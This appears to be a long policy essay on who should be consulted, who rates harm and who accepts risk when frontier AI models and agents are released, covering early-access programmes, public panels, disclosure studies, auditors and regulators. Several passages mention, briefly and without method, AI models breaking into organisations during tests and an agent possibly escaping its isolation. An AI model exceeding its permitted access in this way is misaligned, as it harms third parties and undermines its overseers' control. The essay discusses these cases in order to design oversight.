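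In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic therefore chose partners by the harm an attack on them could do to the public, which applies the wide scope of impact in practice. The 100 million figure is a demanding test, which a regional hospital group would fail even if an attack there would kill patients.

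Early access is mostly help rather than consultation, since partners get a tool but the developer doesn't have to ask them whether to release the model. The developer can still learn things from it that testing the model would not reveal. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found weaknesses in open-source software much faster than volunteers could repair them. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious weaknesses, of which they had fixed 75, or 14%. That share should have risen later, because most of the reports were recent and some fixes go unannounced.

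Serious bugs took an average of two weeks to fix. By convention, whoever finds a bug publishes it after 90 days, so a maintainer who fixed one bug at a time could fix about six before the details of the seventh became public. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic did not say whether it had, but it sent bugs directly, without checking them first, to some maintainers who requested this. An assessor who knew this would expect weaknesses to stay open for longer, and might give a higher harm rating to a model that exploits them.

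OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. In August it offered vetted defenders a model that refuses fewer hacking requests, days after delaying Astra, its most capable model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from frontier models. A developer could easily overlook this harm, because the safeguard that stops an attacker also stops a hospital's security team.

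OpenAI released Astra to Daybreak customers on 3 September, before it was broadly available, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published the same day, OpenAI announced $1 billion of subsidised access and training. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* lists electric grid operators, local government, nonprofits and open-source maintainers among the intended recipients. These recipients are sensible choices, and many could not pay for such tools. But a water utility that first hears of the offer on launch day has little time to prepare and no chance to influence the launch.

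In a related project called Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits check the model's findings before maintainers see them, and leave maintainers "in control of what lands". This is close to consent, and the opposite of how Mythos 5 treated a maintainer in the British tests.

Early access programmes can't replace wider consultation. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced defensive tools. If that means at least 200,000, its first 200 or so partners were at most about 0.1% of them. Partners may also hesitate to criticise a release that gives them an advantage. The programmes deal with criminals who misuse a model, so they would not help a hospital that runs short of a medicine because someone else's AI agent bought it up.

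### Public comment and panels

Public comment works best on rules that apply to many releases. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions to a first consultation and 354 to a survey on the first draft. Harm thresholds are also a good subject for public comment. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) combined a survey of 166 experts with a public consultation on what thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

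Companies have done less consultation on their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored one framework zero on consulting the public or regulators about how much risk is acceptable. Its categories suggest that the framework is OpenAI's.

OpenAI took part in an earlier public exercise on AI risk. The Collective Intelligence Project reported in *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (CIP, 2023) that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk, and worried about relying too much on technology that nobody understands. It recommended careful monitoring after deployment and tests for overreliance. Citizens Foundation (2023), which supplied the polling tool, writes that six participants then discussed the results with OpenAI. OpenAI responded that it had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, attended the discussion and considered the findings as part of its wider work,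 but it did not name a decision that the panel had changed.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, designed a procedure with a clearer link to a decision. *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare* (2022) describes the procedure, which was meant for companies and researchers who wanted to use a planned National Health Service collection of medical images. Applicants would write down the harms they foresaw, discuss them with patients and members of the public at a workshop, and revise the assessment before a committee decided whether to give them the images. The report only proposes this procedure, so it is not evidence that the workshops would change an applicant's system.

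More recent studies have larger samples, but they ask about rather different things:

| Study | Who took part | What they considered |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, October 2025 | 202 people across the US and 52 in Colorado, with control groups | Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people |
| EPFL AI Center, 2025 | 734 survey respondents and an assembly of 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland | AI in general, leading to 20 proposals |
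| Anthropic, November and December 2025 | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Hopes and fears about AI |
| *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, June 2025 | 858 Germans who began the survey, with quotas for age, gender and education | Whether the benefits of AI in legal tasks outweigh the risks |

The control groups in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* make it possible to separate the effect of deliberation from other causes of changes in people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk. These people chose to attend a talk on AI risk, so changes in their views are weak evidence of how the public's views would change.

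In another Stanford exercise, participants deliberated about AI agents. Stanford FSI, a research institute at the university, reports that they preferred agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards such as privacy protections or user control. A yes-or-no poll would have missed that condition. However, participants were mostly judging agents as possible users, and user control would not reassure a patient whose pharmacy's supplier runs the agent. Answers like these are also more useful for choosing safeguards than for setting the impact level, which should reflect the harm before safeguards.

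In a survey commissioned by Anthropic (2026), 64% of Americans feared job losses from AI and 56% feared becoming mentally dependent on it. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* describes the survey as an online poll by YouGov. The legal and company thresholds for harm are based on deaths, injuries and money, so they wouldn't cover much of what these people fear. An assessor could add rows for employment and dependence. In the same poll, 48% hoped for a cure for cancer and other medical advances, but a poll about hopes and fears can't establish how much job loss people would accept in return.

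*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) asked a more useful question, about a specific dispute between a landlord and a tenant. It had people weigh risks against benefits on a five-point scale and asked for their reasons. A developer could do the same with a hospital outage or a closed port.

A consultation with 40 people can produce useful arguments and proposals, but it can't measure public opinion precisely. For a simple random sample, the margin of error on a percentage is about 15 points with 40 people, 7 points with 202 and 4 points with 734. A vote in the 40-person assembly described in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) is therefore not a reliable measure of Swiss opinion.

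Random samples also miss small groups at high risk. If one person in 1,000 depends on home dialysis, the chance that a random panel of 40 includes none of them is 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96%. Even a panel of 202 would include none about 82% of the time, so an organiser has to recruit such people separately.

These studies show that ordinary people can discuss AI rules in some detail and that organisers can run such exercises within a few months. None shows that a developer delayed a model or changed an impact level because of what the public said.

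*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* suggests a good division of labour. It describes assemblies as well suited to judging how much risk a society is willing to bear, which ordinarily doesn't require diagnosing an urgent technical incident. An assembly could therefore fill the gaps in the older scales, for example by deciding how many deaths count as "widespread" or how long a town can go without a pharmacy before the harm is severe. Assessors could then quickly apply its answers to each new release.

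### Stand-ins and whom they speak for

For classes and the public, a developer will often have to ask someone who can speak for them. Each possible stand-in has gaps:

| Stand-in | Whom it can speak for | Whom it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The public in its own sector and country | People abroad, and people harmed by a failure that crosses sectors |
| Infrastructure operator | Itself and, in part, its customers | Customers whose losses cost it nothing |
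| Incident response team | Organisations in its area that attackers might hit | People harmed without any break-in |
| Civil society group | Its members or its cause | People whom nobody has organised |

Regulators are often the best to consult first because they have a legal mandate and can keep information confidential. But a hospital can explain what happens to a ward when the power fails and how long its repairs take, which a financial regulator can't. Hospitals are less reliable on harms that would embarrass them, such as a leak of patient records.

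Incident response teams help organisations deal with cyberattacks, and most countries have at least one. They know how an intrusion spreads and whom to contact out of hours. They would be little help in rating the invoice fault from an earlier section, which did not involve a cyberattack. Civil society groups can describe harms that regulators and response teams are unlikely to mention. A tenants' union, for example, can explain that a ten-day delay in wages leads to evictions. However, the groups with the most staff will answer the most consultations, and the small hauliers whose lorries the agent books and then cancels may have no group to represent them.

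Surveying experts is another common substitute for consulting affected people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, asking them to rate 24 risks and judge who is most vulnerable. Their answers are useful for deciding whom to consult, but they don't replace consulting vulnerable people directly, since an expert may name a group, such as home dialysis patients, without ever having met anyone in it.

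A representative deserves more trust if it has recently consulted the people it speaks for and if they can replace it. A trade association with elected officers meets these conditions better than a consultant does. People in other countries are the hardest to represent, since a developer's own government has little reason to speak for them. A response team or regulator in their own country is probably the best representative available.

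### Secrecy, scale, neglect and delay

Attackers could learn from a consultation what a model can do, as security staff will worry, and the danger grows with the number of people who know. If each of 200 organisations has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The solution is to tell most parties what harm is possible, but not how to cause it. A pharmacist can say how many days' stock the pharmacy holds without seeing any attack code. Only the owner of the software needs the details of its weaknesses, and security researchers already disclose those privately first. A model's existence rarely needs to be secret. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview publicly while restricting access to it.

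The size of the public is less of an obstacle, because a random sample of 1,000 people gives about the same precision for a country of five million as for one of 300 million. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 deliberative processes worldwide, so organisers have plenty of experience to draw on. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI tools could extend small-group discussion beyond the usual tens or hundreds of participants. But it would be a mistake to let a developer's model summarise complaints about itself.

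People who expect a company to ignore them are harder to answer, because many companies will. OpenAI's response to the 2023 panel shows how little a company has to promise. Publishing the answers with the company's reasons, as Seveso requires of public authorities, makes neglect visible but doesn't prevent it. A company can do better by stating in advance what would change its mind. For example, it could commit to raising the level to high if two hospitals show that they would have to stop surgery. Anyone could then check whether it kept its word.

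Delay can also do harm, because defenders, patients and researchers have to wait longer for a useful model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so four extra weeks would use up between 8% and 15% of that lead. Most of the consultation can take place while the developer is testing the model, and a standing panel saves months of recruitment. Where waiting would put people in danger, the developer can release the model to a few vetted users and finish the consultation before widening access.

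### A sequence for one release

Take a developer that is preparing a model able to find and exploit weaknesses in hospital software. A workable plan might look like this, although the number of weeks is only a suggestion:

| When | Whom to ask | What to show them | What their answers can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | A public panel of about 100, plus people at particular risk | Plain descriptions of possible losses | What counts as serious or severe in each row |
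| Before the first internal run with tools | A national incident response team | The test plan, and what the agent could reach if its isolation failed | The level for internal deployment |
| 12 weeks before release | Health regulators and response teams in several countries | Test results in confidence, without working attack code | Missing parties and paths of harm |
| 10 weeks before | Hospitals, equipment makers and software maintainers | Early access, or the weaknesses in their own products | How long the harm would last |
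| 6 weeks before | Patient groups, health unions and pharmacies | Two pages on the worst plausible outage | Who would suffer most, and whether they have an alternative |
| 3 weeks before | Anyone who wants to comment | The draft level for each row, with reasons | Errors and omissions |
| Release day | Everyone who answered | The final level, what they said and what changed | Whether to reopen the rating |

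The second row covers internal deployment, when the intrusions at Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the victims of Anthropic's tests took place. For a small test, a two-hour consultation with people who know how isolation fails may be enough.

The developer should change a row's rating when the answers contain evidence about harm. Suppose it rated the harm to hospitals moderate because it assumed they would fix a weakness within a week. The hospitals reply that their scanners need the manufacturer's approval for every update, which takes 26 weeks. Criminals could shut down the scanners repeatedly in that time, and some patients would get a cancer diagnosis too late. The developer therefore raises the row to high, and the overall level also rises to high under the high-water mark.

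Evidence can also lower a group's rating. If the pharmacies show that they hold ten days' stock and the worst plausible outage lasts three days, the developer can reduce their rating to low. The developer should not lower a rating just because most people approve of the release. If 95 out of 100 respondents expect no trouble but one shows that her equipment would fail and kill her, her evidence determines the rating. Some respondents will exaggerate, perhaps to get free security tools, so the developer should ask for stock records or repair times, not just opinions.

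Raising the impact level three weeks before launch is useful only if the developer can still act on it. The developer could limit the model to vetted users until the hospitals have updated their scanners, or remove the tool that lets the agent attack live machines. If it has already promised customers the launch date, the last consultation only informs the affected parties.

A deployer such as the logistics firm needs a much shorter consultation. It could phone its six pharmacies and three warehouses in a day, ask the freight exchange to speak for the hauliers, and leave the public panel to the developer.

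### Reaching people in an emergency

The same conversations are a good time to agree on how warnings will be delivered. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a law firm's summary of a British code of practice, includes a principle on communicating with users and "affected entities" and supporting them during and after incidents. For named parties, that should mean a phone number that someone answers at night, a second contact, and a rule about how long to wait before trying the second. If each contact has an independent 80% chance of answering within an hour, calling both raises the chance of reaching someone to 1 − 0.2², or 96%. An email to a general inbox is not enough, as the late notice in the Medicare case showed.

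Warnings can also be faked. A thief could phone a warehouse, claim to be from the developer and ask the staff to switch off a security check. Each party should confirm any warning by calling the developer on a number it already has.

The first message can be short, and the sender should not wait for a complete investigation. It needs to include what the agent reached, what the party should do now and when the next message will come. The developer sends the same message to the go-betweens for each class and to each affected country's national cyber agency or health regulator, which can decide whether to use emergency alerts.

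## Who sets the category and accepts risk on behalf of others

After any consultation, someone has to assign the impact level and decide whether to go ahead. In the US federal scheme, a single senior official decides whether to go ahead. NIST defines this authorisation as the decision to operate a system and explicitly accept the resulting risk to the agency, to individuals, and to "other organizations, and the Nation". The official works for the organisation that wants to run the system, while an outside party that could be harmed, such as a port the system could shut down, has no say in the decision.

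Setting a level and accepting a risk are different jobs, although the same office often does both. The level depends mostly on evidence about how bad the harm could be, so whoever knows most should set it. Accepting the risk means deciding that a benefit is worth exposing someone to that harm, which takes authority as well as knowledge. A security engineer may be the best judge of whether an agent could close the port, but that expertise doesn't give the engineer the right to accept the risk on the port's behalf.

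### What entitles anyone to accept it

A government agency has a fairly good claim to accept risk for other people in its own country. Legislators gave it a mission and a budget, and they can cut that budget or question the official who accepted the risk. Voters can replace the legislators. The agency also doesn't keep a profit if the deployment succeeds. The claim is weaker when the system is secret, because voters can't object to something they don't know about. The claim hardly extends to people abroad.

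A private company's directors answer to its shareholders and its contracts bind its customers, but neither relationship gives it authority over strangers. Companies still impose risks on strangers every day, by driving lorries past schools or storing chlorine near a town, and most people accept this. But the companies do so under speed limits and safety permits set by a public body, and often with compulsory insurance. They are entitled to impose these risks mainly because of those outside limits. Frontier AI has few such limits on risks below the level of a catastrophe, so a developer that accepts a moderate risk to a hospital is mostly giving itself permission to impose that risk.

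Being able to pay for the harm would be a partial substitute, but a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 billion could earn $30 million from a deployment with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm to others:

- expected harm to others: 1% × $10 billion = $100 million
- the company's own expected loss, at most: 1% × $1 billion = $10 million

The company expects to gain $20 million, while the deployment costs everyone combined $70 million on average. The largest developers could pay for much more harm than this, but they could not compensate for deaths.

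Contracts make the problem worse when they move responsibility to the weaker party. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises large developers' freedom to pass liability on to deploying bodies, which often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to spot risks. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. A developer and a hospital group can agree by contract which of them pays for harm, but they can't consent to the risk on behalf of a neighbouring hospital.

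### Whether harm to others returns to the company

Some people would say that a company needs no special entitlement to accept risk on behalf of others, because harm to outsiders will lead to fines, lawsuits or lost revenue for the company. Protecting its own interests would then protect everyone else's too. If this is right, a company's list of risks to itself should include most of the ways its AI hurts people.

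Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested this with the filings that companies make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies registered with the SEC must describe their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The study worked like this:

1. The researchers collected incidents from three public databases and merged the duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.
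2. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI in at least one incident.
3. They sorted the incidents, and the passages about AI in the filings, into the same 24 types of risk.
4. For each incident, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and whether it did so in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself.

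Only 1,901 incidents had the filings they needed on both sides. Most of the others involved no company registered with the SEC.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the type of risk behind the Gemini incident in its filings both before and after it happened. Alphabet never mentioned the risk from the search changes in its filings, although it threatened the outlets' revenue and press freedom.

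Half of the 1,901 incidents were of a type that the company did not disclose before or after. The share varied greatly with the harm and the victim:

| Incidents | Risk type never disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security holes | 33% |
| Harm to individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Harm to groups | 53% |
| Harm to society | 78% |
| Harm to social systems, such as the information people rely on, democratic processes and the distribution of power | 98% |

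The rows overlap because the first and last group incidents by kind of harm, while the others group them by victim. Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to social systems.

Companies have been disclosing more. The overall share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For harms to social systems, it fell only from 99% before 2024 to 96% since then.

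Companies had disclosed the risk type in advance for only 1% of harms to social systems. Something about these harms makes disclosure less likely, since the rate is too low to be explained by the companies involved disclosing little in general. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed the risk type in advance for 29% of harms to social systems.

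### How far to trust the coding, and what it says about safety ratings

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled every incident and passage and had to give a supporting quotation for each label. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, labelled samples independently, and a person labelled 100 incidents and 100 passages as a check.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two coders would reach by luck. If pₒ is the share of labels on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, then

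κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Two coders who agreed on 95% of labels when chance would give 40% would score 0.55 / 0.60, or about 0.92. Opus and the person had the same score on incidents, and they scored 0.89 on passages. The two models scored 0.88 to 0.90 against each other on the type of risk. These scores are high, but the human check covered only about 1% of the incidents. The agreement between the models is the weakest evidence, because both come from Anthropic and may share blind spots.

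The figure of one half also depends on how finely the researchers sorted the risks. With seven broad categories, 42% of incidents were of a type the company had not disclosed, and the share fell to 26% when any mention of AI harm counted as disclosure. The one-half figure may also understate nondisclosure, because a vague sentence about AI going wrong can count as a match.

Filings are only indirect evidence about impact levels. A company could rate the harm to elections as high internally, build good safeguards, and tell investors nothing because the harm would not lower its share price. Another could copy a paragraph about AI risks from a competitor and do nothing else about them. The sample is also a poor match for frontier AI, because it includes many crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance and leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not file with the SEC. The databases link OpenAI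 to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

The study is better evidence on the narrower point of whether harm to outsiders appears among a company's own risks. Even there, Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that they observed what companies disclosed, not what the harms cost them. Some undisclosed harms may still have cost the companies money.

### Financial and impact materiality

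Lawyers and accountants call the two positions financial materiality and impact materiality. Under the first, a risk counts if it would matter to the company's investors. Under the second, it counts if it could harm people outside the company, whether or not the company ever pays for the harm. Some European rules on sustainability reporting require companies to apply both tests, an approach called double materiality.

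Financial materiality protects outsiders fairly well when victims know about the harm, can trace it to the company, and have a legal claim large enough for the company to notice. Car crashes usually meet these conditions, and Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents. Privacy violations can meet them too. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement.

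It works much less well for fraud. When criminals run deepfake advertisements on a social network, the victims lose their savings and US law largely shields the platform. In 42% of such fraud and manipulation incidents, the company had not disclosed the relevant risk type. The company's size also matters. A $20 million loss would ruin many small firms, but it is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $100 billion a year. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk type before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in such a company.

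The developer bears no cost if nobody notices the harm. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed, so they would never have sued.

Allmendinger and colleagues recommend that governments use fines to turn harm to others into a financial risk for companies. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices. To make a company take the whole harm into account, a fine has to make up for the cases that go undetected. If a harm of size H is detected with probability p, the fine needs to be about H / p. A $10 million harm that investigators discover one time in five would therefore need a fine of about $50 million. Somebody first has to decide which harms deserve a fine, which is very close to deciding the scope of impact.

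Financial materiality is a sensible test for deciding what to tell investors about their money. Impact materiality is the right test for setting an impact level, because the level exists to match safeguards to harm, and a patient's death is just as serious if the hospital can't sue. But adopting this test does not settle who should apply it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on European sustainability reports which found that companies required to consider harm to outsiders were still less likely to treat harm to affected communities as material than harm to workers or consumers, who are closer to them.

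### Outside auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors use non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. The audits would cover misuse, an AI system's own errors (including those that hurt third parties), theft of models and data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would also cover internal deployment, where the intrusions at Hugging Face and Services Australia began.

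An auditor mostly measures a company against existing standards, which in this proposal are the company's own policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practice. If all of these count only catastrophes, an auditor could truthfully report that a developer complies fully even though its agent might shut down a hospital. Auditors are therefore better suited to checking a level than to deciding whose harm should count towards it.

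The reliability of the check also varies. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which reflects the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and suggest the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the second level, auditors see more and rely less on the company's statements. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. For now, any audited rating would depend partly on trusting the company.

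An outside rating also needs to have consequences. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports. Of these findings, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers could find no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had publicly linked to the finding.

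Some companies probably fixed problems without announcing it, so the share they ignored is probably lower than 86%. Still, a hospital that reads a worrying evaluation usually cannot find out whether anyone acted on it. Governments did little better. The Belfer Center documented some policy uptake for 40 of 211 adverse findings, and binding action in one case.

### Secrets and paymasters

Developers worry that auditors will see trade secrets and that a detailed report will help attackers. Financial auditors and penetration testers routinely handle similar material. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparable arrangements, such as letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises.

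*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends different reports for different readers. The company and the body that oversees the auditors would get the full report. When an audit draws on information from both a developer and a deploying body, each would get the findings relevant to its own system but not the other's secrets. The same approach could extend to affected third parties, such as the hospital in the next town.

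Secrecy does more damage when the company controls what the public learns. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers reviewers who work inside a developer, warns that exit clauses let the developer keep adverse findings from the public, who may be told only that a review took place. The paper also describes a better arrangement, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a report on frontier risks and let METR publish without their approval. Even then, METR removed some context without marking each omission.

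Capture is harder to prevent than leaks, because the company usually pays the auditor and can choose a different one next year. Suppose a system is on the border between moderate and high, and each auditor independently has a 30% chance of rating it moderate. A developer that could quietly try three auditors and publish the lowest rating would have about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting a moderate rating. Brundage and colleagues would require standard terms that prevent this, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

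### Regulators and ministers

Unlike an auditor, a regulator can order a company to act. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can already designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if the developer disagrees. The developer can argue against the designation and later ask the Commission to reassess it. This is a useful precedent for not leaving the final decision to the developer, but the category has only two values and applies to the model rather than to each deployment. It therefore doesn't distinguish a meeting summariser from an agent that tests hospital networks if both are built on the same model.

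Australia's proposal of November 2026 leaves more to the companies. According to Piper Alderman, they would have to identify and manage serious risks from their models and allow independent evaluation. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The developer would apparently still do the first rating. The government has not yet said whether directors could be penalised personally, which would give them a good reason to check the list of affected parties before accepting a risk.

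The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) deals most directly with who should accept the risk. It concludes that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. It puts missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in British safeguards. Developers had assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that they use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

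Under the committee's recommendations, ministers would set the limits, the AI Security Institute would provide the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits, with powers to delay a deployment or pause risky training. This division fits the difference between rating a risk and accepting it quite well, because ministers have the best claim to accept a risk for the public but are usually the least able to judge how an agent might escape from a test. The recommendations don't bind the government, and acceptable harm still has to be defined, which is hard.

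Support for outside checks has become fairly broad. Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, wants independent experts to assess how well companies manage risks. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included auditing and independent evaluators in his proposals for legislation. Such experts would still need someone to say how much risk is acceptable, and there is less agreement about that.

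The time each rating takes limits how many deployments any regulator can rate. If a country had 30,000 deploying bodies and each rating took an analyst two days, the first round would take 60,000 working days, or a year's work for about 273 people. Many ratings would be out of date before the round ended, because the agents would have new tools. A regulator could realistically rate the few frontier models and the most dangerous deployments, and check a sample of the rest.

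### When the government has its own interests

Governments don't always put the public first. New Zealand's example scale for project risks rates damage to a minister's reputation as severe in itself. A ministry that wants a model for its own hacking operations also has a reason to play down the model's danger to others.

Governments also disagree with each other. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham, who wants an international agreement on AI, with President Donald Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails and prioritized winning the AI race against China. The US government's AI institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. The two governments could easily rate the same model's potential impact differently, and neither would have much reason to count harm to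 a clinic in Peru.

One way to limit this problem is to let the government rate only the row for the national interest. Victoria's scale already works roughly like this, since anything at its top level falls under the national government's own rules. The arrangement suits this row because a foreign ministry knows how much harm the loss of its negotiating papers would do, but can't explain this to a developer without revealing some of what it wants to protect.

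The high-water mark also makes the arrangement safer, because a minister who did not care about foreign hospitals could not cancel a high rating in the row for other organisations. But a government could still exaggerate the danger to the nation to keep a model for itself. This option also does not help hospitals, small firms and volunteer programmers, because the company would remain responsible for their rows.

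### One way to divide the decisions

For an agent that tests the security of hospital software, the decisions could be split like this:

| Decision | Who proposes | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| How many deaths or days of closure count as severe | A public panel | Ministers |
| Harm to the developer | The developer | The developer |
| Harm to individuals and other organisations | The developer, after consulting them | The regulator, using an auditor's report |
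| Harm to the nation | National security and foreign affairs officials | Ministers |
| Whether to go ahead at a high level | A named director of the developer | The regulator |
| Whether to go ahead at a low or moderate level | A named manager | The developer, subject to spot checks |

The developer still does most of the assessment because it knows the system best. It loses the final say only where other people would bear the harm. The regulator would see a parish council's meeting summariser only if it came up in a spot check.

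Deadlines would keep the regulator from delaying deployment indefinitely. If it hadn't replied within, say, 30 days, the developer could go ahead with the safeguards for the highest level that anyone had proposed. The developer would then have a reason to submit good evidence early, since that would be its best chance of getting a lower level. Models that could contribute to mass deaths, or whose release can't be reversed, should still need explicit approval. This includes open-weight models, because a developer can't recall the copies.

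Outsiders also need to be able to challenge the level. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the UK committee thinks companies, citizens and MPs have a right to be told who chose the limits, what evidence supports them and how to contest them. A hospital, for example, could then send the regulator its repair times and ask for a new rating, but only if the developer had published the level or at least told the hospital that it was on the list.
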